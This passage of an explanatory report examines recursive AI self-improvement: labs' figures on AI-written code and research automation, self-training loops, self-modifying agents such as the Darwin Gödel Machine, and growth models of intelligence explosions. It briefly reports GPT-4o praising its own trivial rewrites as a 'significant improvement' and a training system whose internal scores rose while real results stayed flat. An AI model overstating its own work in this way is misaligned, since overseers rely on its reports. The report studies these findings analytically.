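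The next cycle can also begin before a model is released. Anthropic's staff had internal access to Mythos Preview before its release, so the model could help with later work while the public was still using its predecessor.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, more than 80 per cent of the lines of code it merges to production can be attributed to Claude. Before the programming tool Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure is conservative in some ways, because the attribution system has gaps and the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

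The company's other well-known figure is that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Both can't be exactly right, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple.

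In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's task list:

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives |
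| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 26 per cent as "driven by" Claude, which leaves out the supervision included in the definition of level 4.

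*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), explains how Anthropic built the index. The company compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude assigned the ratings. Anthropic acknowledges difficulties including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI calls its own first ratings "quite subjective". A modest improvement that moves many tasks from just below level 4 to just above it could also produce a large jump in the share that Claude leads.

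OpenAI says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include choosing the tasks or specify a success rate. In OpenAI's data on actual use, success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

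By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends a night on a hopeless approach adds more to it than one that finds the answer in ten minutes. It therefore doesn't mean that agents did three-quarters of the useful work.

### Why more code can mean little more progress

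Anthropic says the eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure only quantity, and a researcher who finds a way to delete half a program may have done more good than one who doubles its length. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

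Some of the extra code does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic uses this as an example of such work, which includes long-deferred cleanup. Nobody would have scheduled most of those four years of work, so the estimate doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

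The same problem affects shares of tasks. A hypothetical laboratory completes 100 research tasks a month, none led by AI. It then buys an AI system that leads 35 small new tasks and leaves the original 100 unchanged. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 per cent, but the original research is no faster. Real laboratories have surely gained more than this, but we can't tell how much more from the share alone.

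Even when AI takes over existing work, the time saved depends on how long the remaining work takes. Suppose, for simplicity, that Anthropic's percentages describe how people used to divide their working time. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads now takes people no time, and the rest takes as long as before, the same staff can do about 1.35 times as much. If the 64 per cent or so at the "collaborates" level also goes twice as fast, they can do about 2.4 times as much, although the index is the same in both cases.

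Completing more work does not necessarily produce better models. Ten experiments that test minor variations of a bad idea may teach researchers less than one good experiment. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but adds that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks, so a laboratory that automates many tasks could still be slowed by the few that remain.

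Surveys avoid counting lines of code, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, citing research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that developers can overestimate such gains. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The eightfold, fourfold and twofold figures have different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but they get smaller as the measure gets closer to progress itself.

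### AlphaEvolve and a gain of one per cent

Google's Gemini models have helped speed up Gemini's own training through AlphaEvolve, a system for improving computer programs that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplied large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made it 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training by about 1 per cent.

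This is a small but complete example of the development loop, since Gemini helped to make the training of Gemini faster. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster needs about 81 per cent of its old running time, a saving of 19 per cent. For that to shorten the whole training run by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 per cent of the original training time. Even eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would therefore have saved only about 5 per cent.

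Suppose the training run takes 90 days and a whole generation takes nine months. The faster kernel saves a little under one day, or about a third of 1 per cent of the generation time. Google could instead train for the full 90 days and do about 1 per cent more training on the same chips. Either way, the next Gemini would be almost exactly as good at finding faster kernels as it would have been without the speed-up. A second 23 per cent speed-up of the same kernel would save only about 0.8 per cent of the training time, because the kernel now accounts for a smaller share of it. Halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of 1 per cent each.

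A one per cent saving on a very expensive training run is still a lot of money. Google DeepMind also reported that the system cut the time needed to optimise kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which leaves engineers more time for other work. But the direct effect on the next cycle is too small to detect in the new model's test scores.

Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups on its standard test for new models, in which staff give each new Claude some code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic says the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it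 as a real-world training speed-up. Google's engineers had presumably removed most of the easy waste from Gemini's training code long before AlphaEvolve worked on it. A model can therefore far outperform people on an optimisation test and still find only small savings in a mature system.

### What counts as the "self"

Finding the faster kernel did not change how AlphaEvolve itself worked. It made the next Gemini model slightly cheaper to train, and it gave Google a better kernel and engineers with more free time. Somebody who says that the AI "improved itself" might mean the program, the model or the company.

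Model N stays the same when engineers train model N+1. GPT-5.3-Codex is the closest to an exception, since early versions helped with later versions of the same model, but OpenAI's researchers still ran the training that produced each version. In March 2026, Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok that "every successive model is built by the one before it", according to the Los Angeles Times. He was describing a series of models, and he also said that the process was not yet fully automated, so people still do part of the building he attributed to the models.

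The development loop is better described as improving a company, including its staff, models and computers. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone, alongside its human researchers. But a company also gets better at building AI when it hires good researchers or buys more chips, and few people would call that self-improvement. Anyone who treats the company as the self therefore has to separate its AI's contribution from the gains due to hiring and buying chips.

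In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler describes a distributed process in which many tools each make research a little easier. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single self that improves, as in the "legacy view" of one machine that rewrites itself. His main historical example is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, researchers must calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors. They once worked out the formulas by hand for each family of models, which was slow and prone to mistakes. Software such as Theano automated this work, and far more people could then experiment with neural networks. Although Theano was no more intelligent than a calculator, it helped make the deep-learning revolution possible.

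According to Drexler, the process becomes recursive when the AI tools that speed up AI research also benefit from it. Better coding tools help researchers who work on data, faster training helps researchers who work on new designs, and each group's results can improve the others' tools. He accepts that removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change but thinks that removing all of them would be revolutionary. The AlphaEvolve arithmetic supports the first claim. The second depends on how many bottlenecks there are and whether AI can remove the last few, which Drexler doesn't try to estimate. He regards comprehensive automation of research as inevitable but offers little argument for this in the piece.

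His picture also does not fully fit the laboratories of 2026. He emphasises specialised tools, although he allows that language models now provide more general help. At Anthropic, versions of one general model write the code, review it, run experiments, judge whether sessions succeeded and rate how much of the research they lead. This is still not a single mind rewriting itself, but it has much less variety than a network of independent tools, and a blind spot in the model could affect several steps at once.

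Salvaggio's objection to the word "self" starts from the lack of variety among AI agents, which are multiple instances running on the same training. Recursive improvement, he argues, would need diverse input. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that each pass amplifies the same noise. The system needs an outside signal to identify which changes are improvements. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper's statement that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". That signal may be a pass-or-fail test when a model writes code, but there is no comparable test for choosing a research question, so success at coding doesn't show that a model can choose research questions well.

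He supports this with an experiment in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest of the research. They used feedback poorly and kept following approaches that had obviously stopped working. In Anthropic's more successful project on supervising weaker and stronger models, by contrast, people had given the agents a clear score to raise. That difference supports Salvaggio's point about signals.

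The objection applies more strongly to a loop that runs without people than to the one laboratories run today. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the problems, redirect agents that get stuck and decide which results to believe, so the loop is not closed in the way his microphone comparison requires. But if their judgement is what keeps the loop from amplifying its own mistakes, then calling the process "self-improvement" credits the models with work that the staff still do.

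## Repeated self-training and where its gains stop

A laboratory relies on its staff to decide which changes to a model are improvements. Researchers who repeatedly train a model on its own output try to do without most of that judgement. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use "iterative self-improvement" as the technical name for this process in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*. The loop is small enough to run many times under controlled conditions, so researchers can measure what each round adds and when the gains stop.

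### One round, with numbers

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of problems, often several times each.
2. A filter discards the answers that look wrong. It may be a program that runs the model's code, a vote among several answers, or a model that grades them.
3. The researchers train the model on the answers that survive.
4. The trained model goes back to the first step, often with fresh or harder problems.

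*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) shows how filtering can remove most of the wrong answers that models generate. The researchers trained five small models, which differed only in their random starting points, to multiply numbers of up to five digits. When the models had to multiply a five-digit number by a six-digit one, an average of 31 per cent of their answers were right. The researchers then kept only the answers on which at least four of the five models agreed, and 93.3 per cent of those were right.

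The vote needs no answer key. It works because each problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models seldom give the same wrong answer by chance. If each model independently has a 31 per cent chance of solving each problem, four or more models would give the right answer on about 35 problems out of 1,000. If 93.3 per cent of the accepted answers are right, two or three wrong ones would also pass. The filter therefore cuts the number of wrong answers from 690 to two or three, but it discards about 96 per cent of the problems. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so more right answers would pass than in this example, as would more shared mistakes.

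Liu and colleagues explain how one round can help the next. A better model gets more answers through the filter, which gives the following round more to train on. If we drop a small correction, their result says that a model with a share x of its answers correct will, with high probability, reach at least

1 − γ − k/√x

after one more round. Here γ is the small share of problems on which the model does far worse than its average, and k shrinks as the number of problems per round grows.

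With the invented values γ = 0.05 and k = 0.2, a model that starts at 30 per cent is guaranteed to score at least about 58, 69 and 71 per cent after the first three rounds, and the guarantee then stays at 71. A model that starts at 4 per cent gets no guarantee, because too few of its answers are right to learn from. Using four times as many problems halves k, and the guarantee then levels off at about 84 per cent. These are minimum scores, so a real model could do better.

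### From known answers to self-judging models

The modern version of the method began with STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the known correct answer, trained the model on them and repeated the process. Some attempts can reach the correct answer by luck despite bad reasoning, so later researchers also scored the intermediate steps.

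STaR needs problems with known answers. In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues removed that requirement with self-rewarding language models, in which one model both writes responses and judges them, so both skills can improve. In their July 2026 review, Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted case of "a genuinely recursive training loop". However, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that judges its own work may amplify its own biases.

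*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop in which the model also writes the problems. A "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the "student's" weights, generates problems, checks them and guides the student's answers. As the student improves, so does the teacher, which then provides better problems, checks and guidance in the next round. The averaging filters out changes that do not persist from one training batch to the next, but it is presumably less effective against mistakes the model makes consistently.

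### A hundred digits of addition

The longest runs of steady progress come from arithmetic. Lee and colleagues first trained a tiny model of 14 million parameters on two million correctly labelled sums of up to 16 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order, which makes addition easier for this kind of model. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. It reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums without any filtering of those answers.

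Addition with the digits in the usual order was harder. Without a filter, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. The researchers had noticed that wrong answers tended to be too short, so they discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this crude rule, the model stayed above 98 per cent accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits over 60 rounds.

In some of these experiments, later rounds also produced larger gains. In reversed addition, the number of digits beyond its training that the model could handle with over 99 per cent accuracy grew from round to round, so the researchers could introduce several new lengths at once. In multiplication, a similar schedule took the model from five-digit to ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds, where increasing the length one digit at a time would have taken 41. But for addition and copying, the researchers chose the next lengths by looking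 at the model's test scores, which they admit is rarely possible in practice. The gains also consisted of applying one procedure to longer inputs.

In *Recursive Improvement*, the blogger Kellogg first reacted to the paper with "this is it, it's the AI singularity", then decided that it wasn't. He argues that the method takes an ability the model already has and pushes it to its limit. Since most benchmarks have clear answers and problems that somebody could make slightly harder, he expects models to max them out quickly, which would look like "insane progress". His first point fits the experiments well. His prediction about benchmarks is less certain, because most problems lack the exact measure of difficulty that sums have. Lee and colleagues say that how to define difficulty in mathematics and natural language is an open question.

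### Two or three rounds

Most other loops level off much sooner. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs so that they score better on length, modularity or dependencies. The dependency score peaked at round two and the length and modularity scores at round three, and later rounds were flat or worse.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied loops in which a model checks its own answers. They found that the room for improvement fell to zero within a few rounds, and that larger models did not take longer to reach that point.

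| Loop | Filter | Result over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition (Lee and colleagues) | None | Near-perfect up to 100 digits, adding one digit per round |
| Ordinary addition (Lee and colleagues) | None | Collapse within 10 rounds |
| Ordinary addition (Lee and colleagues) | Removes short answers | Over 98 per cent up to 70 digits, over 60 rounds |
| Multiplication (Lee and colleagues) | None | 13.7 per cent on six-digit numbers after 7 rounds |
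| Multiplication (Lee and colleagues) | Vote, and removes short answers | Near-perfect on six-digit numbers after 7 rounds and nine-digit numbers after 31 |
| Proof rewriting (*ImProver 2*) | Selects from the model's own rewrites | Peak at round 2 or 3, then flat or worse |
| Self-checked answers (Song and colleagues) | The model's own judgement | No room left after a handful of rounds |

Even the early gains can have mundane explanations. If each round adds its answers to a growing training set, the model may improve simply because it has more data. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) controls for this by keeping one new solution per question and replacing the whole training set every round, and it still reports meaningful gains. Song and colleagues also warn that training may only teach the model to put its answers in the format the test requires.

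### Why the gains stop

Song and colleagues measure a model's room for improvement by the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of its answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. Suppose a model is right half the time, and 60 per cent of the answers it rates highly are right. The gap is ten points, and training on the highly rated answers can raise the model's accuracy to about 60 per cent. If the model's ratings then no longer separate its mistakes from its correct answers, the next gap is zero and another round of training will not improve its accuracy.

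For some small models, the gap was zero or negative from the start with nearly every checking method, even though they could solve some of the problems. Most models also failed to improve on tasks that depend on retrieving facts, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed is unlikely to recognise the right date. Sudoku is different because someone who can't solve a puzzle can still check a finished grid.

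When the researchers used one model to generate answers and another to check them, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank with the generator's. A loop that improves only the generator therefore shrinks the gap that its gains come from.

Errors also build up. A wrong answer that gets past the filter becomes training data, the next model makes more mistakes, and more of those get past the filter. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche". To test how many errors the model could tolerate, they added false answers to the training data for reversed addition at rounds 5 and 20. Performance held up to a certain level of error and then crashed, and the model tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. Over further rounds, it also got worse at problems it had once answered wrongly, because training kept reinforcing its old answers. According to Chen and colleagues, loops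 that reward a model for confidence have a similar fault, since they most strongly reinforce the mistakes it makes with the highest confidence.

Lack of variety also limits the gains. If a model gives a problem the same answer every time, the filter can only keep that answer or drop the problem. Training on the answers the filter keeps makes the model's answers more alike, and Song and colleagues found that effective diversity fell as the rounds went on. *ImProver 2* similarly attributes its plateau to later rounds turning up fewer new ways of rewriting a proof once the model has absorbed the common and useful ones. Problems that the model never solves contribute no training examples, so they can stay unsolved however often the loop repeats.

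A model with no outside check can keep changing its work without improving it. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), which also uses the label "iterative self-improvement", describes models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In GPT-4o's runs, about 30 per cent of the distinct words were new at each step. GPT-4o described one late revision as a "significant improvement" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation, although it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels. In a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, models criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, but a single outside check at round three restarted progress.

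That result suggests that a loop may need only a little outside information. In a paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own raw output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned, an effect called model collapse. Chen and colleagues accept that a completely closed loop degrades, but point out that no practical system has to be completely closed. They add that nobody has yet worked out how much outside information is enough.

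### Why mathematics and code go further

Chen and colleagues rank the checks by reliability. Formal proof checkers, which by design never accept an invalid proof, rank highest. Tests that run a program are second, since they catch many errors but can miss some. Models trained to act as judges are less reliable, and a model's confidence in its own answer is the least reliable. Across the papers in the review, loops with better checks tended to show stronger self-improvement.

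Mathematics and code benefit because they have the best checks, whereas essays have no equivalent of a failed test, and because a program can often produce endless new problems easily. The ranking is the reviewers' interpretation of the papers, which they describe as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. Most of the papers were also only months old, so few people had had time to repeat the results.

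There are exceptions in both directions. When Lee and colleagues also trained models to find paths through mazes, a vote among three models filtered the answers about as well as a program that could check every move. In the other direction, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a model on code with a real pass-or-fail test. The success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. *ImProver 2* worked on proofs and still levelled off by round three. A reliable checker keeps false answers out of the training data, but it doesn't supply new ideas or keep the training stable.

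### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

Some researchers keep the model fixed and let the system rewrite its scaffolding, the code, instructions and tools that turn a model into an agent. In the best-known example, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set a coding agent to improve its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

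The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The system then tested the new version and kept it as long as it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The final agent's lineage included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

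Later versions could view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and used a model to choose the best. On SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing problems in real software, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full test. The gain on the full test was nearly a third smaller, probably because the search had favoured agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

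In a comparison run, the first agent made all the modifications, even after it had produced better agents. Performance improved at first, but the gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that the better coding agents were also better at improving agents, which is what separates recursive self-improvement from plain repetition.

The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, so the gain on SWE-bench came from improving the agent's scaffolding, which was deliberately bare at the start. Such gains are limited because even the best scaffolding can't give a model abilities it lacks, and Zhang and colleagues say the underlying model limits their system. People also set the tests and the rules for choosing parents, and these stayed fixed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

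The improved scaffolding carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the bare agent scored 19 per cent and the improved one 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23 and 33 per cent. The newer Claude outperformed the older one only with the improved scaffolding.

This doesn't mean models are generally good at writing scaffolding. Chen and colleagues cite a test of "skills", written procedures that an agent loads when needed. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by models produced no measurable gain.

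### From one loop to a laboratory

When a self-training loop levels off, a laboratory can change everything these experiments hold fixed, by writing harder problems, building a better checker or training a new base model. Song and colleagues found that, with some methods of checking, models initially trained with more computing power had a larger generation-verification gap relative to the room they had left to improve. Each new generation of models may therefore have new gains available, even if self-training uses them up in a few rounds, so the early plateaus are weak evidence that a whole laboratory will stall.

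The long runs of progress are also weak evidence that a laboratory will speed up. In the arithmetic experiments, people chose the task and wrote the training procedure, and a model that can add 100-digit numbers is no better at training models than one that can add 16-digit numbers. The Darwin Gödel Machine is stronger evidence, because skill at coding helps with both the test and the next modification, but writing code is only part of a laboratory's work.

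Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that covers more of the process. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no human in the loop, it managed the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal test scores reached record highs while its outside test results stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. This partly corrected for its faulty checker, which few of the simpler loops can do, although people had still set its goal and the range of changes it could try.

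A laboratory gets better at improving models partly by learning from each attempt. Chen and colleagues cite a study of a company's training pipeline that repeatedly trained a model on people's preferences. The model kept the behaviour it had learned, but the pipeline accumulated no knowledge of how to run the next round better, a problem termed "scientific amnesia" in the study. In most laboratories, that knowledge comes from the people who ran the last round and remember what went wrong.

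## When repetition turns into acceleration

A laboratory can learn from every round of development, use a better model in the next one, and still fail to speed up, because the remaining problems get harder as researchers solve the easier ones. Development accelerates only if the gains from learning and better models outweigh the increasing difficulty. Economists often compare these effects using a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

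### The simplest growth model

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips. Its software efficiency, S, is the amount of useful AI work it gets out of them. Research raises S, and more research labour, L, raises it faster. But twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Ideas also get harder to find as S rises.

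The model puts a number on each effect. The returns to adding labour are λ. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress, while at λ = 0.6 it raises the rate by about half. The speed at which ideas get harder to find is β. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one about 1.4 times as hard. The growth rate of S is then

g = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

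If a fixed team of people does the research, L stays the same and growth slows as S rises. This is the usual pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research.

The pattern can change if AI supplies the labour. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. Because L rises in proportion to S, the growth rate varies with S^(λ−β), so growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

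Three hypothetical laboratories illustrate how much depends on r. In each, AI does all the research, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. They differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find.

| β | r | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 5.6 months | 4.5 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
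| 0.8 | 0.75 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 7 years |

In the top row, each doubling makes the next one 1.41 times as hard but provides 1.52 times as much effective research, so the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. In the bottom row, the next doubling is 1.74 times as hard, so it takes longer despite the extra research.

All three laboratories are cases of iterative self-improvement. Every system helps to build a better successor, and no human does any of the research, yet one loop accelerates, one keeps a steady pace and one slows down. Even the bottom laboratory, whose loop slows down, becomes 32 times as efficient in about 40 months, compared with 26 months for the top one.

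The three are also hard to tell apart early on. At the second doubling, the fastest and slowest differ by less than six weeks, which a single delayed training run could hide.

The model leaves out something important, which is that AI researchers might become cleverer as well as more numerous. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls what the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could always choose to spend some of its research on making the AI more intelligent. (He also uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. This passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise has different values, so numbers from the two literatures aren't interchangeable.)

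### What it takes for acceleration to sustain itself

A laboratory that buys more chips every year may speed up even if its r is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress in AI capabilities that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. They distinguish it from three ideas that people often run together with it:

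- A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs become its later inputs. They think this is arguably true of most technologies.
- AI research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost. A company might still employ people, because of regulation or slow adoption.
- An intelligence explosion, in their usage, means that capabilities reach infinity in finite time. This is a mathematical singularity, and a much stronger claim than Good's.

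The model divides the development loop into three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. In the invented laboratories, research labour rises one for one with efficiency, so the last two strengths multiply to exactly 1 and acceleration is self-sustaining if r exceeds 1.

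Cunningham and colleagues then make rough estimates for real laboratories. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, each 1 per cent increase in training compute has accompanied a rise of about 0.065 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, each additional point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to meet that threshold.

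They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported of Mythos Preview, that is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. On these numbers the three links multiply to a little under 0.6, and the paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

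The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a gain in engineering speed overstates the gain in research, because research also needs computing power for experiments. But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made engineers only 1.3 times as productive and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last eight would then be worth around 14 per cent, almost enough to meet the condition.

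Meeting the condition once would not guarantee that acceleration lasts. AI might be very good at improving one algorithm but poor at improving another that is just as necessary. The result would be what the paper calls a "growth spurt", which fades as the second algorithm accounts for more of the total cost. The acceleration might also be confined to narrow skills, such as optimising code, that are enough to keep the loop running but may do little for the rest of the economy.

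Revenue can also drive acceleration, though more slowly. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next AI more capable. If these purchases count as part of the loop, their contribution is added to that of the research links. The research links contribute a little under 0.6, so the purchases would have to contribute a little over 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has estimated whether they do, which would require five more elasticities, including the effect of AI capabilities on economic output, for which there is little direct evidence.

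### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter generations

In the laboratory with r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 90 months, so under the formula, software efficiency reaches infinity after about seven and a half years.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. Most would say the model stops applying at some point before then. He identifies an assumption that makes infinite growth look easier than it is. The formula treats feedback as continuous, so that every small gain immediately helps produce the next. In a real laboratory, engineers have to train and test a new model before it can help anybody.

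He calls the time for one full pass around the loop the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of passes can happen before any given date. Each pass adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the gains are. Infinite growth in finite time requires both of the following:

1. Generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
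2. The gains must add up without limit.

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to one year. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet the condition because their sum grows without limit.

Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. However fast its gains grow, a loop never reaches infinity if its generation times shrink too slowly, but if they shrink fast enough, even adding the same small amount on every pass is sufficient. The acceleration comes mostly from shorter generations. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a simple case in 1985. If digital researchers take two years to double computing speed, and then work twice as fast on the faster computers, the next doublings take one year, six months and three months, and the whole infinite series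 is over in four years.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can revise the code around it in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains probably run out soon if nothing else changes. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months to have an effect, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

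Growth in the laboratory with r = 1.2 would never become infinite if training a model and putting it to work always took at least three months. The formula's doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings, about 45 months in. Under the formula, efficiency then doubles more than once per generation, partly with help from models that nobody has finished training. With the three-month minimum, each generation might still bring a larger gain than the last.

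If each pass instead raises capability by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Growth starts exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then eventually levels off as capability approaches some limit.

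Progress can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity, and Ord argues that this is the default for feedback loops that take time. If an AI's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, and the pattern continued for a year, its ability would end the year about 310 times greater, but it would not become infinite on any date. Ruling out infinity doesn't make the process safe. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year.

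### Cowen's shrinking release intervals

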